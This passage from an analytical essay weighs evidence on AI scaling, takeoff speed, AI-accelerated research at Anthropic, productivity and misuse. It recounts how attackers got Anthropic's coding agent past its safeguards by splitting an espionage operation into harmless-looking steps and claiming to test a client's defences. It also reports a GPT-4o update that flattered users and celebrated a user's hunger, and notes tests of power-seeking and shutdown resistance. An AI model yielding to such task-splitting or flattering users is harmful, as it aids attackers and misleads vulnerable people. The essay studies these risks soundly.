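So far the two curves have differed by at most three questions in a thousand, and where that gap is widest, luck alone would typically change a model's score by about five. The results to date are therefore almost equally likely under either curve (a likelihood ratio close to 1). At a hundred times the scale of the largest tested model, the two predictions are 27 percentage points apart. X can believe the open curve and Y the capped one without either having misread the evidence, and sharing their data would not change either view.

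With a longer test of 100,000 questions, the developer could probably tell these two curves apart, but a cap of 40% would then be almost as hard to rule out as the cap of 20% was before. A curve with the 40% cap would match the open curve to within a tenth of a percentage point on all three tested models, yet reach only 29% at 10,000 units. When scores are low, curves with and without a cap have nearly the same shape, so the developer needs a larger model to see the difference.

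A model built with a tenth of the full-sized model's computing power could settle this disagreement. At that scale, 1,000 units, the open and capped curves differ by about 70 questions on a test of 1,000, and chance would account for only about 12. But building it would still take ten times as much computing power as any existing model used, and it would not reveal a cap that began to matter only at a higher scale.

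Lourie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with loss in their 2026 experiments. They fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss E. They also compared two ways of arranging the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, called pre-norm and post-norm. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested if each arrangement could have its own value of E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same E. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested.

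### Other kinds of scale

The formula L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup> describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and on extra computation when the model is used, which lets it reason for longer or make several attempts. The formula has no term for either, so AI could keep improving even if the returns to pretraining ran out.

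Schaeffer and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect the returns to pretraining, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. With a single attempt, their fitted curve levelled off at roughly 14% of the school mathematics problems, however much computing power went into pretraining. Anyone who looked only at that curve would have concluded that returns were about to end. With about 100 attempts, the limit disappeared and scores rose faster with pretraining, as the exponent in their formula increased from 0.12 to 0.38.

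A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. But somebody has to pick out a correct answer from the 100. That is easy if a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program, and much harder if the answer is a business plan or strategic advice. More computation at the time of use may therefore stop improving results at different points for different kinds of work.

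The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found steady gains in mathematics among models with the same amount of pretraining, so something besides pretraining was improving the models. They compared models after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and post-training made the most difference in mathematics and in following instructions. But a study of thousands of models built in different ways can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better data, or show how much additional reinforcement learning would help.

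### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for earlier kinds of model. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. If the older trend had continued, the record in November 2026 would have been about 146.

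The actual record was 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached on 9 November, beating the previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even the faster trend, which Epoch had fitted to record-setting models up to June, pointed to only 168, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was around five months ahead of that trend and at the top of the expected range. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average, enough to affect whether Fable 5.2 fell inside the range. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point".

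This year's rise in scores is strong evidence against the view that progress would level off by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the scale at which returns will end. Someone who thinks returns will end at ten times today's scale and someone who thinks they never will would both have expected scores to keep rising this year, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1.

The index also tracks scores over time, whereas returns to scale concern how scores change as computing power increases. To calculate them, researchers would need to know how much computing power each developer used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for answering the test questions, and these figures are hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues used an old family of models partly because some newer families come without details of how much data each model was trained on.

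A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. And if AI systems are now helping to improve their successors, part of the rise in the index comes from faster research and would have happened even with less computing power.

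## Why takeoff speed resists forecasting

When AI systems help improve their successors, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Takeoff speed depends on how strong this loop becomes once AI does most of the research. In a gradual takeoff, progress accelerates visibly over several years, while in a sudden one, years of progress arrive within months. Researchers have a standard equation for the loop and decades of software data to put into it, but the data don't show whether the loop would speed up or die down.

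### The feedback condition

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. For AI, let A be software efficiency, or how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, doubling effort raises growth by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

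While people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers can hire. Now suppose AI takes over and the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ−β</sup>

The ratio r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, growth speeds up because each doubling of efficiency boosts research enough for the next doubling to come sooner. Progress continues but slows down if r is below 1.

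If β is 1 and A rises tenfold, the growth rate becomes 1.6 times its starting value when r is 1.2, and 0.63 times when r is 0.8. After a thousandfold rise, the growth rate is four times its starting value in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. The size of β also matters, since with β at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, a tenfold rise in A would multiply the growth rate by only 1.26.

### Estimates of r

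Published estimates of r come from software that people improved. If effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. The 0.92 is an average of four estimates. The one that best fits the model's definition was 1.17, and using that estimate alone would make r about 1.36.

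*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program. It uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and measures research effort by the number of tests the program's developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. A more careful statistical model of the same data gives 0.83. For four other kinds of software, the paper has only an average rate of progress over several years, and it measures effort by the number of research-paper authors.

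Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues from such figures that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year. The table also includes two estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which Tadepalli lists. Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

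| Kind of software | Estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several kinds | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
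| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some reason to take an accelerating takeoff seriously. But only two of the ranges are entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it. Tadepalli's result would be about as likely if the true value were 0.8 as if it were 1.2. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio between those two values is about 1.2. The hypothetical government in an earlier example needed a ratio of 4 before it would sign a limit.

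More data of the same kind would be of limited help. Nobody knows quite what to count as research effort. For chess, it could be the people working on the best program or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the narrower count grows much faster in a young field. The data also describe human researchers, so we can't use them to tell whether a million copies of one model would duplicate one another's work far more than people do, because they think alike, or far less, because they can share everything they learn.

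Tadepalli also objects that, in the basic equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions for an accelerating takeoff. AI must become more efficient, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. It must also become able to do new kinds of task, because otherwise the work that only humans can do will delay everything else. The condition on new tasks has its own version of r, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

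Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an accelerating takeoff, because the inputs are noisy and historical. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in acceleration, and current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Developers could therefore settle part of the dispute about takeoff by measuring and publishing more, without building anything new.

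### Whether computing power would hold research back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and many sceptics expect limits on computing power to stop a takeoff. Ideas for better training methods have to be tested, so a thousand AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

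Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and a developer then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. Its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to pay, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips need not stop a takeoff. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive relative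 to pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments, and AI research could take off on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

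The data don't show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the −0.10 estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The 2.58 estimate is fragile too, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

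People who doubt the bottleneck point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But better algorithms also improve the leading model, and if experiments have to keep up with that model, a developer can run no more of them than before. Researchers could instead extrapolate from small experiments, but scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities. In Whitfill and Wu's model, even extrapolation isn't enough if the AIs doing the research are only as good at it as people are; they would have to keep getting better.

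### Measuring the research that AI already does

AI systems doing research could also save computing power by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing power as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

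That is limited evidence against the most rigid kind of bottleneck. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours of a single chip's time, a tiny fraction of the computing used to train a leading model. The researchers also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. And when they compared the models' final scores instead of computing power, progress hadn't sped up and was still doubling every 14.6 months.

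The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. To find it, METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models.

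Long tasks are slow and expensive to test, and few people have done them, so the measure has become less precise as models have improved. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A few weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and she decided her forecast had been much too low. METR's November figure, from a new and harder set of tasks, is close to her original forecast.

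The growth trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But knowing the trend doesn't help much in predicting whether a takeoff would accelerate. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of that uncertainty.

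Time horizons also mostly cover work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, but it takes time to find out whether a new research direction was good.

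Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but some of it is code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and research involves more than coding. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, a tool that writes it instantly can at most double what the researcher gets done. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings. Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

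METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

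The speed-up in AI R&D has surprised even people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI is multiplying researchers' labour. Software is only one source of AI progress, since developers also add computing power, and researchers' labour is only one input to better software. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up. She concludes that the multiplier must be about ten, though much more or much less is plausible. Anthropic's staff give an informal estimate of about twelve.

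Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling is evidence against strong versions of the computing bottleneck, because progress sped up when labour grew faster, even though computing power grew no faster than before. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Allowing for that, Tadepalli finds, reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, doubling progress takes a 3.5-fold increase in labour if research computing stays fixed, but only a doubling of labour if research computing doubles too. Anthropic could settle the disagreement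 by publishing how much computing power its researchers used.

### Whether the early stages would give warning

People who expect a gradual takeoff can point to Anthropic, where AI sped up research well before it could do all of it, and outsiders learned of the speedup. Time horizons give a rough idea of how long this intermediate stage might last. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would go from doing half of the work to 99% of it in about fifteen months. That would be fast, but people would have time to notice. But the estimate assumes that long tasks are hard only because they are long, and models still lag on tasks that need judgment.

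The last tasks to be automated may also matter most. If the remaining human tasks strictly limit the pace, automating half of the work can at most double the speed of research. Automating 90% allows up to a tenfold speed-up, and 99% up to a hundredfold one. An observer could see years of moderate gains and still be surprised by how much research speeds up when AI takes over the last few tasks.

Warnings can also arrive late and be hard to interpret. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's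 mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. That was almost four months after mid-July, about the time it takes the time horizon to double.

Even a clear and timely warning would mostly be about how soon AI will automate research, not about what happens afterwards. METR's findings, for example, made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, because computing bottlenecks may appear later.

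In the feedback equation, an early speed-up reveals little about r, because effort jumps when AI first learns to do research tasks, whatever r is. Suppose effort rises tenfold while software efficiency triples. With β = 1 and r = 0.8, the growth rate doubles (10<sup>0.8</sup> ÷ 3 is about 2.1), although it will fall once the jump is over. With r = 1.2, a 4.6-fold rise in effort would produce the same doubling, and growth would then keep accelerating. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether effort rose tenfold or 4.6-fold, and Cotra's estimate is much too rough for that.

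A developer could measure r directly by handing its research over to AI, keeping its stock of chips fixed and seeing whether progress sped up, but a takeoff would begin the same way. It could run a smaller test, such as letting AI do all the research on a chess program. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials to measure σ. Such trials could rule out some extreme views, but each side could still doubt that the results apply to the most advanced models.

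The table shows what the full experiment would look like if β were 1 and software efficiency initially grew at a rate of 2.7-fold a year, close to Tadepalli's estimate of today's rate. The figures are multiples of software efficiency at the handover.

| Years since AI took over | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 19 |

With r at 1.2, the equation makes efficiency infinite after five years. That can't happen, so efficiency must reach some limit first, and nobody knows where that limit is. After one year, the two cases differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic. After three years the difference would be obvious, but by then the software would be at least ten times as efficient in either case.

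The real experiment would probably run faster than the table shows. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates after that. At three times the starting rate, each year in the table becomes four months. METR's comparison at Anthropic needed about a year of data, and by then the developer would have reached the third row.

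## What only wide use shows about economic value and misuse

A developer could study takeoff speed privately, with its own models and chips. It needs wide use to learn how much AI will earn for the firms that buy it and what criminals will do with it, because the answers depend on millions of people outside the company. Rivals have reason to care about both, since economic value is part of the prize they are racing for and misuse is one of the ways racing harms them.

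A laboratory test shows how a model handles the tasks the test's designers thought of. Once the model is on sale, users find purposes that nobody tested, firms take years to reorganise around it, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Much of this can't be known until people act. Some behaviour is also so rare that it appears only in a very large number of conversations.

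### Failures too rare for a test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, at random. A developer that tries 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of seeing the failure. After release, 10 million uses would produce about ten failures, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000.

If a flaw makes a model fail about once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 prompts will show no failures 99% of the time. A model without the flaw would always pass, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the flaw is absent (a likelihood ratio of 1.01). With 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a flaw just below that rate would appear about 3,000 times in 10 million uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once, the developer would need about 3 million prompts and some way of checking every answer.

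Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen a thousand times a day.

### Trials with programmers

Early evidence on economic value came from laboratory tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a basic web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, took 56% less time. But few programmers spend much of their time writing basic web servers, and Copilot's training data probably included many of them.

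*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

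The trial's result would have surprised anyone who had looked only at benchmarks. A few months earlier, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had estimated the time horizon of the best models at about an hour, though it cautioned that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, and a computer scores them. But the projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding human reviewers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart of time horizons as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

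The slowdown finding was soon out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks its trial probably underestimated the time savings, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50), and 30% to 50% of those it asked said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for 50 of a programmer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the programmer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps,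 the trial will show a saving of only 17%. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, and by the time everyone uses AI, there may be nobody left to compare them with.

Asking people is easier but less reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap probably arises because some of the extra work, such as an interactive chart, isn't worth much. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

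### From more code to more output

Even if AI makes each programmer faster, the firm may not produce more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The tools included assistants, which suggest code, and agents.

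| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Saved changes to code | 9% more | 20% more |
| Batches of code submitted for review | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

The extra code from agents was delayed at review, where people check it before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. The pattern may be different in open-source projects. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared the habits of 669 developers before and after they adopted agents. Reviews became faster and more lenient, but the same happened in projects without agents, so the agents would have seemed responsible if the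 study had lacked a comparison group.

All this makes it hard to interpret the volume of code a company writes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done if a line of code is as good as it used to be, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

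The wider economy has changed slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Over roughly the same period, the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues track grew more than twentyfold.

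Perhaps firms need years to reorganise before AI raises their profits much, or perhaps benchmarks exaggerate what AI is worth. Modest profits in 2026 are about as likely in either case, so two governments could read the same statistics and disagree about AI's economic value. Chen and Stratton's results slightly favour slow reorganisation, since a firm can change how it reviews code. So does customers' spending on AI, which has far exceeded forecasts, although some customers may be paying for gains they only hope to see. A few more years of use should distinguish between the two explanations, because if AI is worth more than firms now get from it, their profits should rise as they reorganise.

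### Trials in schools

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that the pupils' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That is more than a year of typical progress, and stronger pupils gained most.

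*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor added. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

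The trials differed in country, age group and product, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But how people use AI probably explains some of the variation in results. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers took a comprehension test after working with or without AI. Those with AI scored lower, except when they had used it to explain things rather than do the work for them. A benchmark of how well a model explains algebra can't predict whether pupils will ask the model for explanations, ask it for answers or ignore it.

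These trials also show that researchers can learn how people use a product without releasing it to everyone. Testing in eighteen schools was enough to learn that pupils barely used the tutor. But results from one setting may not hold in another, so researchers have to keep running trials.

### The misuse that developers expected and found

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

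OpenAI also limited the length of the model's answers because it expected long articles to be the main danger. When it studied long answers in a pilot, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which can make other content look popular, might be the greater risk.

As AI models have become more capable, they have attracted more capable attackers. In January 2025, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* described state-backed hackers who used its Gemini models mostly to do familiar work faster, such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described similar use that October. A month later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations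 and broken into a few of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got round its safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking steps and telling the model that it was testing a client's defences.

Someone who had read only the January report would have underestimated what was possible by November. But the reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. A company can report only what it detects on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers may never appear in any report.

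### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and its tests had missed that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

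OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

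A few hundred well-chosen prompts might have been enough to reveal this fault before deployment and prevent the episode, since sycophancy was neither rare nor unforeseen. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it, and the company had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its checks before release tested for it. It has since added a test.

More use alone would not have helped. The trial with a small group of users was already a deployment, and its results were misleading because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when such trials look good, and will let volunteers try some models early and report problems directly.

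### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Jones and colleagues found a way to predict some rare failures before release. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that got a safe answer today still has some probability of getting a dangerous one tomorrow. The researchers measured that probability for each prompt in their test, usually by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than asking the same question millions of times.

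Most of the danger comes from the worst prompts, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that if the worst prompt has a 10<sup>−k</sup> probability of getting a dangerous answer, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides k by roughly the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance (k = 8) and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (k = 4), then k halves with each tenfold increase. Without having seen a dangerous answer, the developer can forecast a chance of one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

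Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and resisting shutdown, although a model's answers may not match what it would do in real work.

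The forecasts depend on the ten worst prompts in the test, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompt after release as the developer tried before it. The researchers didn't study attackers who change their approach after a refusal, or users who find new purposes for the model. And the developer must know which behaviour to look for. In 2020 OpenAI might have been able to use the method to forecast how often GPT-3 would write political propaganda, but not to discover that people would want it for medical spam.

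Releasing a model in stages can reveal such surprises at a smaller scale. If a service handles a billion uses a day, giving 1% of its users a new model produces 10 million uses on the first day. A one-in-a-million failure will almost certainly occur among them, though somebody has to be looking to notice it. A one-in-a-billion failure would take about 100 days on average to appear, so the developer might well not see it before the full release.

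Usage records can give early evidence of economic value. Epoch AI studied contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, which are probably an upper limit on the time saved, since nobody would have done all of that work by hand. METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, but had records from only seven people in one month. Such studies are quick and cheap, but they mostly describe keen users at companies that build or test AI.

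### Iterative deployment and its critics

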